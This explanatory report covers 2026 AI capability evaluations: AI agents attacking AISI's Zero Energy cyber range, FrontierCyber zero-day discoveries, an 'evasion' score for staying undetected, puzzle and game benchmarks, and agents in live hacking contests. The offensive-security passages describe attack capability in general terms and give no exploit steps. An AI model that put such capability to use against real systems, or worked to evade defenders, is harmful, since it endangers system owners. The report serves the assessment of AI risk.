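Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably solve this network, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI has tested the models on only one network of this kind, and it might contain a mistake that is unusually easy to exploit.

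That is less of a worry given how the models succeeded. According to Thesis9, the Astra models treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this on its ranges before. An agent that works this way is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar network than one that goes through a list of known techniques.

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP report, says the speed of progress surprised AISI. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

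#### Five hours and five months

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and an agent got through it in five hours in the fastest of twelve runs. The median run took about three times as long. As Thesis9 points out, some news coverage mistakenly presented the result as a model doing in five hours what had taken people five months.

A fair comparison would need skilled people to attack the same network. The 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones serves this purpose, but it can't be applied to Zero Energy, which AISI considers significantly harder, though it can't say precisely how much harder.

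#### What the test left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This was the right choice for measuring ability, since a refusal is not evidence of skill or the lack of it, but the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. OpenAI said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

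Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team was watching the network to investigate alarms, shut the agent out or change passwords while it worked. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give defenders on a real network time to notice something.

AISI also made a setup error that gave the models more initial access to the range's internal systems than it had intended. They still had no login details, but according to Thesis9, AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the models can break in from outside. The error matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, because agents start that range with network access too. AISI plans to give the next version one starting point outside the network and another inside, to test breaking in separately from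 attacking from within.

Other differences from a real company could have made the task easier or harder. The network is smaller than most and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves fewer ways in but also less to search. The agents could not look anything up because they had no internet access. AISI had already tightened its controls on internet access after the incident it disclosed in August.

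AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This seems right for what the models can do on a network where nobody responds to the attack, since more time or a better harness could only help them. It's less clear for a defended company, where the response might make an agent do worse.

### FrontierCyber: real products

Zero Energy has no planted route, but testers still built the network for the test. FrontierCyber instead uses current products that people can buy or download, including mobile devices, databases and hosted software. Each challenge sets a security goal, and testers can verify whether a model has met it. The models are not told where to look or how to attack, according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*. They may need to exploit a zero-day, which is a flaw the product's maker does not yet know about, or a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

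Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, on the same 226 challenges. Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, all levels | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The total rose from 15% to 38% from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so predicted difficulty is evidently a poor guide to what these models find difficult, at least below the Elite level. Predictions may be especially unreliable here because nobody can know how hard a flaw is to find before somebody has found it.

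A score of 38% on FrontierCyber isn't equivalent to 38% on a CTF set, where every challenge has a solution. Some of the 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra left unsolved may have no solution, so the best possible score is unknown. The Elite result could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that some of those products have no flaw that anyone could exploit in the time allowed.

Its successes include several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol did not find. Irregular describes three of them in general terms. One, in a widely used open-source database system, let an attacker run commands on the server. Another affected the part of a common browser that runs web-page code. The third let an app on an up-to-date mobile device alter text messages that it had permission only to read. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the makers.

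The browser result needs a qualification because Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the layer that confines a successful attack to a small part of the computer. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. This caveat doesn't apply to the database flaw, which was still present in the latest release at the time of testing. The database result is probably the best single example of an agent producing something that matters outside a test.

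Irregular did this work with OpenAI and compared only OpenAI's models. AISI has also tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far, so neither test can show whether OpenAI's newest models are ahead of their rivals at this kind of work.

### Hardened targets, live defenders and detection

Irregular and AISI appear to disagree about how well the newest models attack strong defences. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, systems with all their protections in place. But AISI says its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework.

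OpenAI's definition of that level removes much of the conflict. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second route, since the models worked out their own way through a network with strong controls. FrontierCyber is more relevant to the first, where the evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra found serious flaws in widely used software but solved no Elite challenge. "Hardened" can also describe anything from a small company network that follows good practice to the best-protected products on the market.

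On the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. It must have averaged about 66% on those nine, so it still fails in about a third of its attempts at scenarios it can solve.

Some of these scenarios include responsive monitoring tools, which bring them closer to live defence, but the tools' behaviour is fixed. A human team can guess what the attacker wants, set traps or disconnect a machine as a precaution. In April 2026 AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, because undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from each other. Zero Energy, the hardest range it has reported on since, did not include a responding team. RAND's *AI agents put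 offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

In one case from RAND's experiments, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. A defender who interrupts one agent but doesn't fully repair the damage may therefore leave the next agent a shorter route. Most published scores come from attempts on a fresh copy of the network, so they wouldn't reflect this effect.

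Staying undetected is the one skill in which Irregular found almost no progress. In its Atomic challenges, this skill goes under the name of evasion:

| Group of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The whole set has only 22 tasks, so the evasion group must be small, and a few tasks that neither model can do could keep both averages near 50%. Still, GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench while its evasion score barely changed, so getting better at breaking into systems doesn't seem to make a model better at hiding. Zero Energy can't show how much this weakness would matter in a long attack, because it had no defenders to respond when an agent set off an alarm.

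## Puzzles outside security

Models do much worse on paper puzzles than on network attacks. An agent attacking a network gets a result from every command and can use it to correct a wrong guess. On a paper puzzle, it gets no feedback until it submits a final answer, and it often must first work out what the question is. The best published score on the puzzle-hunt set EnigmaEval is still below 40%. By contrast, on a set of games that respond to every move, the best score rose from under 1% to 100% between March and November 2026, though the top score needed a specially adapted harness.

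### Puzzle hunts

An open version of EnigmaEval, released in July 2026, has 1,161 of the original 1,184 puzzles. The five top scores in Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* all correspond to whole numbers of puzzles out of those 1,161:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 456 | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 431 | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 427 | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 295 | 25.4% |
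| Claude Opus 4.8 | 273 | 23.5% |

Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so the order of the top three is unreliable. The list includes no GPT-6 model and no Claude model from the autumn, and the newest models would probably score higher.

The leaderboard combines normal and hard puzzles, so it's unclear how many of these successes come from the hard set, whose puzzles take five or more complex steps and offer few chances to check progress. Epoch AI says frontier models still score near zero on the hard set, which would mean that Fable 5 solved almost none of those puzzles, but that description may be older than the top scores.

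*Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says in passing that models have already solved most of the problems in EnigmaEval and PuzzleWorld, a similar set. It gives no score, and the leaderboard contradicts the claim about EnigmaEval, since Fable 5 failed on 705 puzzles. The claim may be true of the GPT-6 models.

*PuzzleWorld* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores how far a solver gets as well as whether its final answer is correct, so it can measure progress in failed attempts. It divides the solutions to 667 puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly event where people solve puzzles together, into an average of 5.4 steps each. The progress score is based on how far through these steps the solver's last correct step is. GPT-4o assigned the progress scores, which agreed fairly well with human scores on a sample of 20 puzzles.

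| Solver | Puzzles solved | Steps right |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 14% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 40% |
| People new to puzzle hunts | 14% | 23% |
| Enthusiasts | 44% | 52% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues revised the paper in April 2026, but its newest model is Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025. The human figures are rough because each group had only nine people, who tried four puzzles each. The novices solved 5 of 36 and the enthusiasts 16 of 36. Li and colleagues did not test expert teams, but assumed from their record at real events that they would score 100%.

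The step scores are more informative than the low totals. OpenAI's o3 got no steps right on most puzzles. Its average step score was 40%, so it must have averaged about 80% or more on the others, yet it finished only 14% of all the puzzles. It seems to have failed either at the start or near the end. The enthusiasts' average step score and completion rate are much closer together, which suggests that people who got well into a puzzle usually finished it.

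Li and colleagues explain both kinds of failure by reading through o3's attempts. At the start, the model tended to commit to its first idea. One puzzle used musical notes to combine binary numbers, Morse code and flag signals. o3 spotted the Morse code and kept trying to read everything as Morse, even as it ran into more contradictions. The later failures were often visual. In a puzzle built from four interlocking loops, o3 answered the word clues correctly but lost the layout when it turned the picture into text. In 16 of the 30 failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the step that went wrong involved spatial reasoning or something a person would have sketched.

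Testing models on puzzles from a new hunt avoids the risk that they have already seen the solutions. The MIT Mystery Hunt of January 2026 drew more than 5,000 people in about 280 teams, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Irpan (2026), who played on a 32-person team that finished the hunt, thought language models had made a small difference to the team's solving time. Afterwards, users of the forecasting site Manifold gave a few of the text-only puzzles to GPT-5.2 Pro. It solved one in 41 minutes and another in 16 minutes with five letters supplied.

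Irpan's team got stuck on the first of these and recovered its answer only by working backwards from a later puzzle. So by the start of 2026, a model could occasionally beat a strong team on a single puzzle. But both puzzles were close to mathematics and programming, and the users chose which ones to try.

Text puzzles have become much easier for models since then. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected puzzles from a website where hobbyists post them for one another and the person who posted a puzzle marks the correct answer. On a sample of 255 puzzles without images, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. The models had no tools and gave a single reply to each puzzle, so agents might do better.

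Seventeen of the puzzles were not solved by any of the nine models tested. For nearly every model, the hardest types included ciphers and puzzles the site labels "enigmatic", meaning that they don't explain what the solver is supposed to do.

Some puzzle writers had added hints to their puzzles. When Sharma and colleagues removed the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol went from 21 correct answers to 17 on 38 such puzzles, and Opus 5.5 went from 20 to 14 on 40. Some of the drop could be chance, because answers also changed between runs on puzzles that never had hints. But nearly all of it was on puzzles with two or more hints, as one would expect if the hints had been helping the models.

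### Finding the rule

Hints from puzzle authors range from a nudge to half the solution. Hong and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the experiment with 40 new puzzles, each consisting of one to three line drawings and no instructions except how to submit an answer. Agents had an hour per puzzle and could write programs to examine the images, but they got no feedback on whether they were on the right track.

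The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 26.7%, but its results varied widely by puzzle type. It succeeded in 80% of attempts at spatial puzzles, such as folding a marked sheet into a cube, 13% of attempts at puzzles that needed outside knowledge or a search under constraints, and none where it had to infer a rule from examples. Spatial work had been o3's main weakness on PuzzleWorld. The two sets are too different to compare directly, and the spatial puzzles given to GPT-6 Astra usually show the solver which operation to perform, but the o3 finding shouldn't be applied to current models without a new test.

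Hong and colleagues then chose ten of the puzzles and wrote two hints for each. One stated the rule. The other, a control, explained only how to represent the puzzle, in case any extra text would help. Three OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the weaker GPT-6 Luna, tried each puzzle three times under each condition:

| Type of puzzle | No hint | Control hint | Rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
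| Spatial | 39% | 44% | 61% |
| Search under constraints | 4% | 15% | 22% |
| Rule from examples | 0% | 4% | 85% |
| Outside knowledge | 17% | 11% | 33% |
| All ten puzzles | 12% | 17% | 51% |

This is good evidence that the models could usually solve the rule puzzles once they knew the rule, but it comes from very few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with three rule puzzles and nine attempts at each, which would mean the jump from 0% to 85% was from 0 to 23 successes in 27 attempts. The search puzzles stayed hard even with the rule, partly because agents tried every combination instead of using the constraints to rule most of them out.

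The usual mistake was to find a rule that fitted some of the examples and submit an answer without checking the rest. The puzzle Closed Stock makes this mistake easy. Arrows link numbered seals to one another and to small pictures, and the solver has to realise that linked items form compound words. One seal points to a horn and a box. SHOE fits both, but so does POST. The solver can't choose between them until the end, when all 15 words have to form a single closed loop. The loop runs HORSE, SHOE, STRING, so the word must be SHOE. The agent that solved the puzzle had kept both words as candidates until that last step.

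It's hard to say how well people would do on these puzzles. Two experts confirmed that each one was fair and had a single answer, but they had the worked solution, which made their task much easier than solving the puzzle from scratch.

Models have improved quickly at puzzles whose rules are stated in full. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 Snowflake puzzles, which are related to sudoku, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026). In October, newer models solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, usually in under a minute. The two sets of puzzles differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

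#### The linguistics olympiad

Linguistics olympiads also ask solvers to infer rules from examples, and one model did better than nearly all the human contestants. A problem gives a few words or sentences from an unfamiliar language with their translations, and asks the solver to translate new ones. Suppose that in an invented language "tamo" means dog, "tamolo" dogs, "seru" bird and "serulu" birds. Comparing the two pairs shows that the plural adds "l" and repeats the word's last vowel, so if "piki" is cat, "pikili" is cats. The first pair alone would also fit a fixed ending, "-lo". Real problems have several such rules that interact.

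In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues gave models the five individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which were confidential until the contest. Members of the official jury graded five systems by the same rules as the students, without knowing which system wrote which solution. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The other three, all built on smaller open models, did worse than half the students.

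The jury noticed that students tended to explain a whole problem with one compact analysis, while models went from question to question and sometimes explained the same feature in two contradictory ways. Even the best models missed broad patterns that students saw. The organisers had asked the models for a separate explanation of each question, which may have encouraged this.

Opus 4.8 reached gold level on these problems, yet the newer Opus 5.5 solved no rule puzzles in Visual Cipher Bench at its best setting. One likely reason is that the benchmark presents its puzzles as images. Another is that an olympiad contestant knows from the start that the examples follow a grammar, while an agent looking at the drawings must also work out which parts are examples and what kind of rule to look for. Scoring is also stricter in the picture puzzles, where an answer with one wrong character gets zero.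 The olympiad jury gives points for each correct form and each rule, so a contestant can win gold with quite a few mistakes.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. At each turn the agent sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and it has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the test and keeps some games partly private so that developers can't tune their systems to them.

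*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the benchmark's scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. An agent scores 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as those people did. An agent that scores 70% may therefore have solved more than 70% of the levels but used more actions than people did on some of them.

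The scores below are for the partly private games. Those up to July come from Zeng and colleagues, the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Time in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
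| By early December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets long. Under the standard harness, an agent that has spent 20 moves working out what a switch does can lose much of that work if its notes are poor.

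Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. Other results partly support this. Zeng and colleagues built a more elaborate harness and reported 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, up from 13%. They reran the games that went badly at a higher setting and kept the better result, but this would not raise the score by 80 points. The July models evidently had far more ability than the standard scores showed.

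But most of the improvement between July and September must have come from the model rather than the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol essentially the same help with memory that GPT-6 Astra had in September. Tripling either of Sol's earlier scores gives at most 40%, while Astra came close to 100% with similar help. Astra also scored eight times as much as Sol on the standard harness.

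The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher on it than GPT-6.2 Astra. But that ranking partly reflects how well each model takes notes, and Gemini 4 Argon's jump from 50% to 97.5% suggests that this can matter a great deal. The adapted scores are a better guide to whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar game, and they show that it can.

GPT-6 Astra cost less to run with more reasoning, contrary to the usual pattern. On the standard harness, its full run cost $48,090 at medium effort and scored 38.6%, while at maximum effort it cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. Thinking longer before each move led it to make fewer moves. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own.

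### A wrong guess and its correction

James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, follows one attempt closely enough to show an agent changing its mind, which a score can't show. James wrote a text adventure with ten rooms, in which the player has to find three keys and unlock a final door. The hardest part is a crank that turns a round room some distance away. The passage north from the foyer into the round room opens only when the two doorways line up. Earlier models had turned the crank repeatedly without finding out what it did.

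Claude Opus 5 first guessed that the crank turned the foyer. It turned the crank, walked to the foyer, saw no change and dropped the idea. It then guessed that the crank released a gold lock further on. It turned the crank again and went to check the lock, writing in its notes that it could also see on the trip whether the foyer's north arch had changed. The lock was still shut, but on the way back through the foyer the agent noticed that the north passage was open, and from this it worked out what the crank moved.

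Both guesses were wrong, but the agent could check what followed from each one. The second check was useful because the agent had planned to look again at a room it had already ruled out. The agent was also lucky that the crank stopped in the right position. It had apparently walked past the open passage once without noticing.

The agent had more trouble with a later puzzle, in which it had to focus light through a magnifying glass. It went through three wrong ideas and seven failed turns, and at one point it put down the lantern it needed and nearly left without it. It finished the game in 76 turns, compared with a minimum of 48. An agent playing without the solution is unlikely to reach the minimum, because experimenting uses up turns.

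James had adjusted the harness the night before, so the result may not be due to the model alone. The harness also made the agent keep a map and update its hypotheses at every step, a habit that Hong and colleagues found missing in most failed attempts at their picture puzzles. Another model, Claude Fable 5, had worked out the rotating room in two of three earlier trials but had never finished the game.

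### Hiring puzzles

Some companies use hard puzzles to find staff. The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network with all its parameters and invited people to work out what it did. The network output 0 for nearly any text.

Jane Street describes how a university student called Alex solved the puzzle. The numbers in the network were all whole, so somebody must have designed it by hand. The last two layers checked whether 16 values matched a stored target. Alex gave the whole network to a general-purpose solver to find a matching input, but the solver never finished. Days of simplification cut the problem from about 2 million parts to 75,000, and a different solver reduced it to 20,000 variables, but it was still too large.

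Alex then stopped analysing the network and considered how someone would design a puzzle to resist brute-force search. The designer would want a function that is easy to run forwards but impractical to run backwards. The standard example is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The network's layers repeated in 32 blocks, which was consistent with this idea. Alex compared the network's inner values with several common hash functions and found that it was computing MD5.

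Alex then spent two days on an apparent bug, which turned out to be a real mistake by the designers but didn't help solve the puzzle. The intended last step was to guess the hidden text, two English words, by trying many pairs. Alex had already tried this with the 10,000 most common words, but the list was too short, so the correct approach looked wrong. A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million ordered pairs, and one of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion, which is still manageable.

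Chatbots helped with small parts of this. ChatGPT suggested common hash functions, and Gemini wrote a version of MD5. Jane Street doesn't describe giving an agent the whole puzzle, so there is no agent result to compare with the days Alex spent on it.

Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers does have scores for AI. Applicants rewrite a program so that it runs in as few steps, or cycles, as possible on a simulated machine. Yi, in *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, lists Anthropic's published results and adds two more:

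| Model | Cycles (lower is better) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,164 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,790 | An ordinary session |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,579 | Two hours in the harness |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,363 | An improved harness |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,347 | Yi's session |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,280 | Yi's session, continuing from GPT-5.4's result |

The best human result in two hours was about 1,790, the same as Opus 4.5 achieved in an ordinary session. Anthropic redesigned the test because, once a model could match the strongest applicants within the time limit, a good submission no longer showed that the applicant was good.

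Yi's runs were almost autonomous, with Yi typing about five short sentences in all, mostly to tell the agent to keep going when it stopped early. Yi ended the experiment after both models got stuck for about an hour. Anthropic says the best human result with no time limit is substantially better than 1,363 cycles, but it has not published the number. Yi concludes that people are still ahead, which may well be right, but without the number an outsider can't check whether 1,280 cycles beats the best human result.

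The test suits agents because every attempt produces a number that shows whether a change helped. But the agent can't know whether a much better approach exists. An agent stuck at 1,280 may have run out of ideas or may be close to the limit, and the undisclosed human record is the only evidence that it has run out of ideas.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, combines this sort of constant feedback with the need to discover rules. The agent has to write a program that behaves in the same way as an existing one. It can run the original as often as it likes but can't see its source code or use the web. As with an unfamiliar game, the agent learns the rules by trying things, and it can compare its version with the original at any point.

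Clark, in *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Four more had a run above 99%, which would score no points in a contest that requires an exact answer. Models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program for working with evolutionary trees, for $100 to $400. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code.

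On one task, Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that makes the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast, but the wide range mostly reflects how hard it is to estimate human time for work this long. The count of 17 is also generous, because a single perfect run is enough to add to it.

The agents did worst on ruff, which checks Python code for errors and bad style, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a program that verifies the origin of emails. A likely reason is that such programs contain many special cases. An agent can copy only the behaviour it thinks to trigger, and it can easily miss a rule that applies to one input in a thousand, even if it can run the original program many times.

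## Results in live competitions

In a live contest, an agent attempts new challenges at the same time as human teams, and the organisers publish the scores. Agents beat most entrants in large open contests in 2025, but Claude solved no challenges in two of the hardest contests. In July 2026, an agent working alone came 18th of 21 in the final of Codegate, an elite contest in South Korea. Many leading teams now use agents too, so the rankings often compare an agent working alone with people who are using agents.

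### What the scoreboard leaves out

Anthropic gives several reasons for entering Claude in contests. Organisers write new challenges for each event, which rules out contamination. The other entrants, who range from school students to professionals, provide a human standard. The deadline also stops testers from improving a model or its harness until it passes, although they can still try new prompts during the event.

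The main weakness of this evidence is that organisers seldom record which tools an entrant used, how much it spent or how much a person helped. Rankings also group AI teams together regardless of preparation, which varies widely. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that one AI team in a 2025 contest, CAI, spent about 500 hours building its system, while another, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing systems.

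DARPA, the US defence research agency, kept much better records of its AI Cyber Challenge. Only automated systems competed in the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They spent a total of about $359,000 on computing and language models, or roughly $152 per successful task. Language models accounted for only $82,000, so counting their cost alone would miss more than three-quarters of the spending.

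Some organisers control AI use instead of recording it. The Swiss university EPFL banned it at the 2026 final of LakeCTF, where ten teams had eight hours to solve about 20 challenges on site. A ban makes the human scores easier to interpret, and it is easier to enforce when organisers can see the players.

South Korea's AI hacking defence contest awarded its prizes on 2 December 2026, after 40 of 260 teams had reached the final. *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (안, 2026) reports that the final used four Korean AI models and included a hidden mission in which contestants built agents to solve security tasks autonomously. When teams work with the same few models, differences in their scores depend more on how well they use them.

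### Claude's seven contests in 2025

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025. Five were CTF contests:

| Contest | Entrants | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | Mainly high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs Human CTF Challenge | Open to AI and human teams | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Airbnb's contest | Technology companies, by invitation | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
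| PlaidCTF | Expert teams | 0 | – |
| DEF CON qualifier | Expert teams | 0 | – |

Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams there. Claude was still far behind the best teams, and after the contest Anthropic did not expect it to do well at the DEF CON qualifier.

At Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days. Extra time barely helped with the challenges it couldn't solve quickly. This was typical of models at the time, and newer ones might not stall in the same way.

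Speed also affected Claude's place in the AI vs Human contest, which it joined 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that if Claude had started on time, it would have come 22nd instead of 30th, and first instead of fourth among the eight AI teams. It would have solved the same 19 challenges either way. Claude also had the advantage of running as several copies that worked on different challenges at once.

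The other two contests were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student "blue teams" keep a network running while a "red team" of security professionals attacks it. Claude came 10th of 28 in a regional qualifier and 6th of 9 in the regional final. The qualifier result is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the students.

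These contests exposed failures that a set of short puzzles probably wouldn't. One server played a text animation of an aquarium whenever somebody logged on. A person would have ignored it, but it filled the model's working memory and triggered an automatic summary. The new copy of Claude that received the summary no longer had the information that it had been trying to log on, and Claude never got into that server.

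In the qualifier, Claude repeatedly summarised its own progress to stay within its memory limit. This generally worked, but Claude eventually began writing vaguely philosophical reflections instead of defending the network. Anthropic doesn't fully understand why. Its staff had also mistakenly given Claude an outdated tool for running commands, which caused part of the poor performance. With better tools, Claude managed several machines and operating systems coherently in the regional final.

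### Agents in larger human fields

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, used two contests to compare AI agents with people. In one of them, AI vs Human, four of the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, according to The Decoder, and the best finished in the top 5% of all teams. The best agents therefore had little room to score higher.

The other contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much harder, with 62 challenges and nearly 18,000 human players. The best of four AI entrants, CAI, solved 20 challenges and came 859th, which put it in the top 10% of all teams but only the top 21% of active ones. Many challenges required connecting to a remote machine, but most builders had designed their agents to work on local files, so the results partly reflect the limits of the harnesses.

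Palisade also fitted a time horizon to the Cyber Apocalypse results. The agents had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that took the top 1% of human teams about 78 minutes. A typical professional would presumably need longer, so this figure isn't comparable with horizons based on ordinary experts' times.

Later in 2025, Palisade tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in three contests, and it placed 25th of 368 active teams, 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, describe this as outperforming 90% to 95% of competitors. But GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across all three contests. Many human teams evidently solved very few, so an entrant could place in about the top tenth while failing most of the challenges.

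GPT-5's speed is more impressive. Reworr and colleagues picked out three hard challenges, which it solved in about 35, 24 and 20 minutes. About 8% of human teams solved the 35-minute challenge. The paper gives the human solve rate for the 20-minute challenge as both 9% and 7%, and has no figure for the 24-minute one because the organisers took down the contest's website.

On the challenge that GPT-5 solved in 35 minutes, the median human team took 5 hours and 52 minutes and the fastest took 25 minutes. The clock started when the organisers published the challenge, so the median probably includes hours that teams spent on other challenges or asleep. The fastest team's time is therefore a more informative comparison.

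These runs were not fully autonomous, because a person pasted each challenge into ChatGPT or gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When an answer from ChatGPT failed, the person pasted in the error message and the model corrected its solution. The three hard challenges took two requests each. This steering was very light, and a harness could easily automate it.

### Codegate 2026

Codegate's 2026 final offers a better test against elite teams. CTFtime (2026) lists 388 teams on the scoreboard for the preliminary round in March. The top 19 advanced to the July final, where they joined Blue Water, the previous year's champions. The Korean university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum built the 21st entrant, an agent that worked without human intervention. It took part as a guest, so it didn't have to qualify and couldn't win a prize.

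The agent's rank changed a lot during the 24-hour contest. 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, reported it in 18th place with 750 points after one hour. Three hours later it was 7th, and an official said it had briefly been higher. 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reports that it finished 18th. The Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won.

The agent's mid-contest ranking may have been too high. An official said early in the contest that many teams had solved challenges but were checking their answers before submitting them, so the scoreboard understated their progress.

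The agent did better than nearly all the best young players in the contest but worse than most of the best teams. It came second in the junior division, in which 20 contestants under 19 competed individually, and eighteenth against teams, beating three from a very strong field. Neither of 김's reports names the model behind the agent or gives its budget, so we can't tell from the result how other models would have done. The result also predates GPT-6.2 Astra.

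The teams that beat the agent may also have used AI. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that a strategy of combining several AI models decided who won. The article also concludes that the agent has yet to surpass human strategy and judgement on complex problems. That may be right, but the ranking alone can't show how much of the leading teams' advantage came from judgement and how much from better use of AI.

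### How dynamic scoring rewards the rare solve

Codegate uses dynamic scoring, under which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. The exact rule varies between contests. Suppose that 21 teams play under this one:

value = 500 − 20 × (n − 1),

where n is the number of teams that have solved the challenge. A challenge that only one team solves is worth 500 points, and one that all 21 solve is worth 100. The contest has eight ordinary challenges, which agents can solve, and two hard ones, which they can't. Here are two versions of the final scoreboard, one from a year when few teams have agents and one from a year when they all do:

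| | Few teams have agents | All teams have agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary challenge | 6 solves, 400 points | 21 solves, 100 points |
| Hard challenge A | 3 solves, 460 points | 3 solves, 460 points |
| Hard challenge B | 1 solve, 500 points | 1 solve, 500 points |
| Team that solves all ten | 4,160 points | 1,760 points |
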